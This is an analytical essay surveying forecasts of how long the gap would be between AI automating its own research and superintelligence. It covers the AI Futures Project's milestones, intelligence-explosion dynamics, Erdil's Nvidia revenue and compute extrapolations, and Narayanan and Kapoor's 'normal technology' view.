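# Forecasts of a long gap between automated AI research and superintelligence

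## From automated AI research to superintelligence: what is being forecast

Automated AI research is the stage at which AI systems can design, run and interpret AI research without humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are working towards automated AI research, and forecasters disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow it. Some expect a gap of months, because AI systems doing the research could improve their own successors faster than any human laboratory could. Others expect years or decades, because experiments, chip manufacturing and real-world data collection cannot speed up as much as thinking can.

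Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a vast amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until it performs well. Training takes computing power, or compute, which developers also use to test research ideas and run finished models. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. The length of the gap matters particularly to alignment researchers because much of their work consists of building a model, finding where it misbehaves and correcting the fault in that model or the next one. They could repeat this process many more times in ten years than in ten weeks.

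### The milestones

"Automated research" and "superintelligence" are hard to date without sharper definitions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has supplied some. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), defines a company as having reached a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could pass that point while some of its human staff still contributed, so SAR is a slightly weaker condition than automated AI research. The two should occur close together, so SAR is a workable marker for the start of the gap.

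An earlier publication, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), separates two skills that a SAR must have. The SAR must be able to do all of a project's coding and must match the best human researcher in "research taste", which covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. To make this testable in principle, the AI Futures Project imagined dropping a system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though it only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI compute. Superintelligence is a higher standard. A superintelligence exceeds the best human in a field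 by twice the gap in ability between that person and a median professional, and does so at virtually all cognitive tasks.

SAR concerns one occupation, whereas TED-AI and superintelligence concern nearly all of them, so getting from SAR to either one requires broader abilities as well as greater skill at research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic models of AI improving AI, allows for a system that gets rapidly better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other economically valuable work. It also points out that a company may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption, even if AI could do its research at the same cost.

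### How the feedback loop works

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism behind a short gap to policymakers. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems, and these enlarge it further.

A company whose AI systems have just become able to do all of its research could use the many chips it already owns to run many copies of its best model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how many, using OpenAI as the example. OpenAI has enough compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes an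 expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models do. Even the low end is about a thousand times the few thousand researchers whom leading companies employ.

This workforce then looks for better software, meaning algorithms, training data, code and ways of organising research. If it finds a method that halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If it finds a training method that produces a more capable model from the same compute, each researcher improves. Either discovery makes the workforce more productive as it looks for further improvements.

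Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will keep speeding up. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, arguing that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. Progress accelerates if each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. If each doubling takes longer, AI is still improving AI, but progress slows, and superintelligence may have to wait for more chips.

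In a software-only intelligence explosion, progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which can be true of an equation but which hardly anyone expects to happen literally.

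AI can also help to design better chips and build more of them, but that loop is much slower. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to complete one pass through a loop its "generation time". This can be seconds for an AI system that redesigns its own scaffold (the software around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions). It is months for improvements to pretraining, the long first phase of a training run, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Much of the disagreement about the gap is over how far software can improve before further progress depends on better or more hardware.

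### Three intervals that are easy to confuse

A forecast about advanced AI may concern the time from now to automated AI research, from automated research to superintelligence, or from superintelligence to large effects in the world. The gap refers only to the second interval, but people often confuse the three.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work. This milestone is broad and close to TED-AI, and the forecast doesn't specify how much of the 20 years would come after AI had taken over AI research. Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones separately. They think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Those dates imply that AI might cover much of the distance to superintelligence quickly, though TED-AI still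 falls short of it.

A superintelligence might also take a long time to change much outside computers. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technological progress. Scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. Someone could therefore expect superintelligence within a year of automated AI research and still expect hospitals and power grids to change little for years afterwards.

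Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast, which he has since brought forward, combined a late date for automation with a short gap to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's publication that month, his median for an "automated coder", an AI able to replace a project's entire coding staff, was the middle of 2032, and he left a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Yet he also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder. Since automated coding comes before automated research, the gap between automated research and superintelligence would be even shorter. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that a later start might even make the final stretch faster, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. A forecaster could just as coherently expect automated research next year and superintelligence in the 2050s.

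### What might stretch the gap

Most arguments for a long gap rest on a limit to progress that a larger workforce cannot remove just by thinking harder. Ideas may run short, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more effort. A million researchers working at once will also often duplicate one another's work. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips does not, most of the new researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. More chips would shorten the wait, but chip supply depends on factories, equipment and power, which take time to build.

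A lack of data might also prolong the gap. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks of whether they worked. In biology, getting the answer may require slow, costly laboratory work, so a system could become superb at AI research while still lacking the data it needed to master other fields.

Tasks that resist automation could also slow progress, since a project's pace depends on the parts people still have to do by hand. If such a task is part of AI research, it delays automated research and therefore the start of the gap. Only tasks outside AI research, such as building data centres or running physical experiments, can lengthen the gap itself.

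Slow adoption of AI, which economists call slow diffusion, might affect the gap less directly. Firms and institutions take time to reorganise around a new technology. If they adopt AI slowly, its developers may earn less to spend on chips and gather less data from its use. Forecasters disagree about whether slow adoption would slow the research or only delay the effects on everyone else.

### Training runs and the time they take

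Some processes take time no matter how many researchers are available. The most important is the training run, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more for some current models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expected them to stop growing at around nine months, which it thought developers would reach in about 2027. A longer run would not make economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later. Faster research should therefore shorten the best length for a run, since the model being trained would go out of date sooner.

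If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, AI could improve only four times a year, however capable the workforce became. Developers have two main ways around this. They can improve an existing model through post-training (further training after the initial long run), give it better tools, or make it cheaper to run. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute needed, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a more capable one in the same three months. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

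Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made the fullest attempt to quantify the delay in a rough 2025 research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The note starts from the estimate that, without retraining, AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs must also become twice as fast, which uses a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The calculation assumes that a developer can spread a run over enough chips to finish it in half the time. If that isn't possible, the delay could be much longer.

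Forethought also built a toy model that gives a bigger delay. In it, AI research becomes fully automated while a training run still takes 100 days and algorithms are already doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times today's pace. The explosion then takes about 16 months with retraining, compared with about 5 months without it. The 20% figure is lower because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, whereas in the toy model automation arrives while runs are still long. If the first run takes 30 days instead of 100, retraining roughly doubles the length of the explosion instead of tripling it. Training runs would therefore delay the explosion more if automated research arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually. Neither calculation includes improvements to an existing model, which could make the explosion faster.

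Ord thinks generation time likely has a floor, because every route to better AI probably needs some minimum amount of time. Growth could accelerate while generation time was falling. Once it reached the floor, if each generation still improved AI by the same proportion, growth would settle into a steady exponential and later level off as AI approached some upper limit. That exponential could still be very steep. With a floor of one month and a doubling each generation, whatever measure of capability was doubling would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

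The time that training runs take is therefore a good reason to doubt a gap of a few weeks, but a weak reason to expect one of decades. In the slowest case Forethought tabulated, retraining lengthened the intelligence explosion from 8 months to 27. A gap of twenty years would require the software feedback loop to weaken, or to depend on something much slower than a training run.

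## Broad automation first: the multi-decade forecasts from Epoch researchers

Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, built his April 2025 forecast on the idea that if AI research needs ever more chips and data, it depends on production that involves a large part of the economy and is much slower than a training run. He accepts that AI may one day speed up its own development enormously, but he thinks it will do so by automating ordinary work on a vast scale, so that a much larger economy can supply more chips and data. On this view, simulated researchers in a single data centre couldn't do that alone, and rapid progress starts only once AI has automated much of the economy.

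Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He gave about a 10% chance to something close to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold at some point in the next decade while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled over at least a few months.

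That low figure rests partly on Erdil's view that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code and interpreting results, and on his expectation that experiment compute and data would run short. He also distrusts the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency, some of which he helped to produce. These measures are based on the assumption that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but he thinks most of the important methods take large experiments to discover and help only in large training runs. Software progress might therefore slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. He called these arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a software-only explosion was about as likely as not.

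### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

Erdil wanted a trend he could extrapolate to forecast a date. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so he used revenue instead. He chose Nvidia's because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both large technology companies and AI laboratories.

Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. He cut this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

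If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown almost linearly, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought linear growth was too pessimistic and settled on a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. His precedent was the internet industry. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since then.

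Nvidia's growth has slowed less than that. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter. Over the year to October 2026, its annualised revenue rose by nearly $60 billion a quarter, three times as fast as the straight line. Data-centre sales grew 143% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 110% in the year to October 2026. Those sales almost quadrupled between the two periods, and under Erdil's rule two doublings should have halved the growth rate.

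Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was equivalent to about $463 billion a year, roughly five and a half doublings short of $20 trillion. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, at the early end of the range from Erdil's extrapolation without a slowdown. If his 30% slowdown began now, reaching $20 trillion would take 14 to 16 years, depending on whether growth fell in steps or smoothly, which puts the date in the early 2040s. Eighteen months of very strong sales have therefore brought his central estimate forward by only a few years. The date depends almost entirely on when growth slows, which can't be determined from the revenue figures so far.

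The threshold is also doubtful. Employers could replace workers with AI that costs far less than their wages, and Nvidia receives only part of what customers pay for AI. AI could therefore automate all remote work while Nvidia's revenue was still far below $20 trillion.

AI developers' revenue is a more direct test, and Erdil has said that he gives it particular weight. In November 2023 he thought the leading laboratories might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 podcast with Barnett, he said this had been too pessimistic and called the error probably the most informative evidence he had seen. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI had passed $40 billion a year by August 2026 and Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion. Their combined revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105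 billion since the start of the year.

You and Bye don't assume this will last. Coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and growth may already have slowed during 2026. The two companies nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter, then took about four months to double it again. You and Bye would expect annual growth in a maturing industry to drop from threefold to twofold and then to 50% or less. No such drop has appeared in the yearly figures, so Erdil's forecast has so far been too slow, judged by the evidence he prefers.

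### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil also estimated when the world would have enough chips to do people's work. He assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, or one two-thousandth as many. If the price of computing keeps falling on trend, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years. $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or 10^26 a second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains.

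The comparison assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing as the people it replaces. Computers already do some tasks with far less, but Erdil thinks their advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to what evolution shaped people to do, which follows from Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at unsupervised tasks with many steps, such as researching a report.

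In the podcast he used chess to explain which abilities evolution has shaped. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing, counting better software as well as hardware, to improve from club player to world champion level. People must therefore differ enormously at chess, which suggests that evolution never optimised them for it. They differ much less at assembling furniture, in Barnett's example, so Erdil and Barnett expect such ordinary competence to be harder for AI to match.

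Chip supply has since grown faster than Erdil's calculation requires. To get from the 2024 total to 10^26 in 20 years, it must grow about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* has since reported growth of 2.6 times in a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly 40 million by late 2026, or one for every 200 people. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision Erdil used, so each counts as about one brain. At the current pace, chips would match all human brains in 2032.

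That pace might not last. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

It is also unclear how many workers a chip can replace. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. If the stock of chips keeps growing at the current rate, it will be around 100 million H100-equivalents by then, which works out to about one copy per H100-equivalent, close to Erdil's assumption. But the same memory could run billions of copies of an efficient open model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 500 times as many workers as the brain comparison would give, with the caveat that current AI can't do everything those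 workers do.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil divided the AI industry's revenue by its number of chips to argue that AI makes poor use of its computing power. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents and the industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. That is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, even though the models had improved dramatically. Erdil saw no reason to expect a big rise before AI had automated the wider economy, and thought the figure might fall by 2030.

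Revenue per chip may already have fallen. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Dividing that by 40 million H100-equivalents gives about $5,000 a year for each. Both calculations are so rough that the difference may mean little, but revenue per chip has plainly not risen sharply.

Many of those chips do other work, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The company's annual revenue was then roughly $21 billion, or about $12,000 per H100-equivalent. Anthropic may be moving away from this ratio of revenue to compute, since its revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Part of the contrast with OpenAI is due to accounting, because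 Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI books only its own cut.

Revenue per chip could stay flat even if the work is becoming more valuable. When developers compete for customers, prices tend to follow the cost of running the chips, so customers may keep most of the benefit from better models. Revenue per chip could also jump once AI can do a whole job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* calculates that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, 15 times the market rate. Millions of such engineers would presumably drive down the price of their work, though the essay questions this. Erdil's measure has held up well so far, but it might give little warning of a sudden change.

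### A late start or a long gap

Much of the 20 years in Erdil's median forecast would pass before the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence began. He doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general, so AI would take over both at about the same time, around 2045 on his median. AI would already be close to TED-AI by then.

His essay gives no date for superintelligence after that. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another former Epoch researcher, expect explosive growth once automation is widespread. *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with both men, summarises their view as an economy that doubles every year afterwards. An economy growing that fast could expand its chip supply very quickly. Superintelligence might then be a few years away, so Erdil's overall forecast is compatible with a fairly short gap.

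The bottlenecks Erdil describes would produce a long gap only if he is wrong that AI research will be among the later jobs to be automated. Suppose AI took over AI research in 2027, but shortages of compute and data limited further progress until AI had automated the rest of the economy in about 2045. The gap could then last nearly two decades.

His comparison with brains gives little support to that argument. Even if OpenAI needed one H100-equivalent for each simulated worker and used only a tenth of its 2025 stock for research, it could run 170,000 simulated researchers, while the leading companies employ a few thousand human ones. A chip shortage could therefore keep AI from doing everyone's job long after it stopped preventing the automation of AI research. Whether the simulated researchers would have enough compute left for their experiments is a separate question.

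### The broad-automation thesis and GATE

Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic case for this order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to AI company leaders who expect AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up science. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about the same amount. Public and private R&D together therefore account for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

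The American economy also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that companies will use it that way because they can't capture most of the benefit of research.

This is a good argument about where the economic value will come from, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve. An AI company can use better algorithms in its own products, so it has a stronger reason to automate its own research than to automate biology. AI research also doesn't have to become a large part of the economy. A small share of the world's chips might be enough to produce much better models, if research could progress without a matching increase in compute.

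Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research could by itself cause rapid progress. In AI, experiment compute and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in the other software fields they compared, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. They also point out that better programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without causing an explosion of discoveries. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual.

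Their evidence that research is hard to automate applies less well to AI research. They reviewed the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. Many of the others involve handling tissue samples, toxic materials or specialised equipment. AI researchers do almost all of their work on computers, so they rarely face that obstacle. Erdil and Barnett's other requirements still apply, including coordinating with colleagues and finishing long, complicated projects.

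In 2025, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and several colleagues also published a model of broad automation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). It links compute and algorithms to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and investors can spend part of the increase on more compute, which allows further automation and speeds up growth. The dates the model produces depend heavily on the user's assumptions, because nobody can yet measure some of its most important inputs, such as the amount of compute that full automation would take.

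### Disagreement among current and former Epoch researchers

These forecasts were individual researchers' views, not a shared Epoch position. Erdil's essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its authors' own views, and he wrote that many of his colleagues expected automation much sooner than he did. Barnett was one of them. In the podcast, Erdil's median for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's median for 30% growth was about 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70–80% sure that even human-level AI would produce it. He and Erdil agreed that broad automation would matter more than a data centre full of brilliant scientists, so that view doesn't by itself imply a multi-decade forecast.

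Erdil's own timelines have shortened. In November 2023 he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 40 years. In the podcast he said about 30, and in the April 2025 essay his median for a similar milestone was about 20. Barnett asked him why he didn't "update all the way", since a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction could have anticipated the next revision. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

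All three men have since left Epoch and founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI laboratories. The laboratories train their models by having them practise tasks in these workplaces and grading the results. Besiroglu told the technology site The Decoder that the goal was to "fully automate work". Mechanize has started with software engineering, which is ordinary paid work, as the broad-automation thesis would suggest, but also a large part of AI research. For the same reason, the boom in coding agents could be an early stage of either broad automation or automated AI research.

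The founders' clearest public dates still appear to be from spring 2025, when Erdil and Besiroglu both forecast 2045 or later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts from 15 people and groups, including those two. Forecasts generally moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu's did not. Everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

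Some current Epoch researchers take a fast software explosion more seriously. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) call it "quite plausible" that AI would quickly leave human experts far behind once it had automated all of AI research, or at least say that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this. They are less sure how soon such AI could build specific futuristic technologies.

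This judgement isn't directly comparable with Erdil's 10%, because Denain and Ho assume that AI has already automated AI research, whereas Erdil's figure includes the large chance that it won't do so within the decade. He put the chance of remote work being fully automated in the same period at 30%. If AI research is about as hard to automate, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating it first, his numbers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of a software explosion once AI research is automated. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because research automated near the end of the decade would have little time to accelerate before the forecast period ended. Denain and Ho differ from him more clearly on timing, since they think an intelligence explosion might come within a few years.

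## AI as normal technology: progress limited by the outside world

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor don't expect the explosive growth that Erdil expects after a long wait. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI suddenly leaves people far behind. They call AI normal because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but only as fast as people and institutions could adjust to them.

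Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as their median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it and give no date for superintelligence. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy but couldn't have predicted computers. Their work bears on the gap because they doubt that automating AI research would by itself lead to superintelligence.

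### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often treat as one thing called "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt to it.

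Narayanan applied a slightly revised version of the stages to software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Models improved quickly, and companies built coding agents that made them useful to programmers. Many programmers began by letting the agents write code with little supervision, found that this was a poor way to build production software, and worked out more careful methods. The last stage, which he calls adaptation, has hardly begun. He speculates that firms might one day have AI write software for each team instead of buying one product that billions of people share, and that this could leave little need for software companies. He expects this kind of reorganisation to take decades.

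The obstacles differ from stage to stage. New methods depend on new ideas, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggests that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. Products have to be reliable. If an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks always handles the same 70%, a company can safely give it those. But an agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task would be nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined made this distinction. When the team measured reliability separately, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

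Mistakes in medicine can be fatal, so the limits there are stricter. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. Scott Alexander quotes this example in the AI Futures Project's reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Developers struggle to anticipate every condition in which doctors will use a complex model, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI in such fields lags decades behind AI research.

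"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories, which took 40 years, as its precedent for the last stage. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing it with an electric engine and were disappointed. The large gains came once they realised that they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and so could arrange the whole building around an assembly line. This also required new labour laws and changes in how they trained and hired workers.

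Automating AI research would speed up the invention of new methods and might help with products, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption and adaptation to stay slow. That alone is an argument about when AI will change the economy. Slow adoption and adaptation would lengthen the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence only if AI can't keep improving without real-world use, for example because a model has to do professional work to learn it. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, attributes to them the stronger view that capabilities improve only as fast as real-world use supplies feedback. Whether that view is right depends on how much a model can learn before anyone deploys it.

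### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object that the word "intelligence" covers both capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that capability doesn't turn into power automatically, because people and institutions decide what a system may do. This is their reply to the familiar story in which a machine becomes more intelligent, gains more power over the world as a result, and ends up beyond anyone's control. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their summary, in which they use the distinction to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous.

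This view allows for very capable AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could consult AI systems like oracles and leave most of the big decisions to them. The post suggests that such systems would have to reason much as people do, and questions why anyone would call them normal. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the executive would keep the power, however capable the system, because the executive can sign contracts and ignore its advice.

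They also deny that biology sets the limits of human ability. Narayanan argues that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent because they have more knowledge and better tools, even though human brains have not improved. He sees AI as another such tool, so a better model also makes the people who use it more capable. He describes a race between people working with AI and AI acting alone.

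Comparing AI with humans who use AI makes the end of the gap hard to date. The AI Futures Project measures a superhuman AI researcher against the best human team working without AI. If the team can use the latest models, the standard rises with every release, and AI might never beat it. The gap would then be endless only because of how it was defined, and its length would be a poor measure of what AI could do.

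The objection that superintelligence is incoherent is also weaker when superintelligence is defined by tasks. It may be difficult to measure whether AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the question makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this in their guide, where they call superintelligence incoherent *or impossible*, depending on the definition.

The case for "impossible" is that performance on many tasks has a ceiling. No intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the chaotic atmosphere amplifies tiny errors in the starting measurements until the forecast is worthless. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have such a limit, and that people are already close to it. For example, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,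 particularly if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Those predictions have the merit of being testable, but a low ceiling on performance at two tasks doesn't rule out superintelligence. An AI system might be superhuman at chemistry, chip design and computer security but no better than a good human team at forecasting elections, and it would still worry most people. Superintelligence would be impossible only if performance had a low ceiling across a large share of cognitive work, and Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that it does.

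### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In late September 2026, Narayanan wrote about the automation of AI research in a Substack note. Anthropic had published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's work, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan praised Anthropic's openness but disagreed with those readers. He wrote that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating a task is different from automating a whole process. Even automating a whole process may not speed up progress, he argued. Faster progress need not amount to recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds its own successor, and RSI need not cause an explosion.

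Narayanan began with software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all code, software output would increase enormously and software engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since more or less reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. They still need engineers, he observes, and although they release software moderately faster, it isn't clear that users are better off. Engineers have also learned more about the problems, which include burnout and code that is hard to maintain. He expects AI research to go the same way. The "Automation Level 4" line on Anthropic's chart may reach 100% without any sudden change when it does.

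Narayanan explains in his keynote that writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's work. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, fit it into customers' systems, maintain it and take responsibility for it. If AI cut coding time to zero and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan suspects that the other parts are growing as the coding shrinks, which would make the gain even smaller.

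The same arithmetic gives very different results near full automation. If people had to do only a tenth of the original work, a project could go up to ten times as fast, and if they had to do only a hundredth, up to a hundred times as fast. Software engineering is therefore good evidence about what happens when AI takes over one large part of a job, but much weaker evidence about the gap, which begins when AI has taken over all of AI research.

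Narayanan doubts that the human share of the work will shrink to nothing. He thinks people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He made a similar point about radiology in a June 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. He knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. Radiology may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, because hospitals answer to regulators and can face malpractice suits, whereas an AI company can let a model choose the next experiment whenever the company thinks the model will choose well.

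If interstitial work keeps people in AI research, it delays the start of the gap but doesn't make the gap longer. The chart suggests that the start is still some way off. Anthropic put level 5, the highest, at zero, and Narayanan reads that level as full autonomy on individual tasks, which is still short of a model that builds its own successor.

### The production-progress paradox

Another of Narayanan's arguments could apply even after people no longer do the research. Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has been advancing more slowly. He and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox, the subject of their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* People can see at once that a laboratory is producing more, but they can recognise real progress only in retrospect, so they end up rewarding output. Narayanan thinks AI makes the problem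 worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models come to have similar ideas.

This is a reasonable objection to measuring the automated workforce by its size. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Narayanan estimates that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide contribute ideas to AI, so the automated workforce would be many times larger. But if the 20 million were copies of one model, with the same hunches and blind spots, they might explore fewer directions than the people they replaced.

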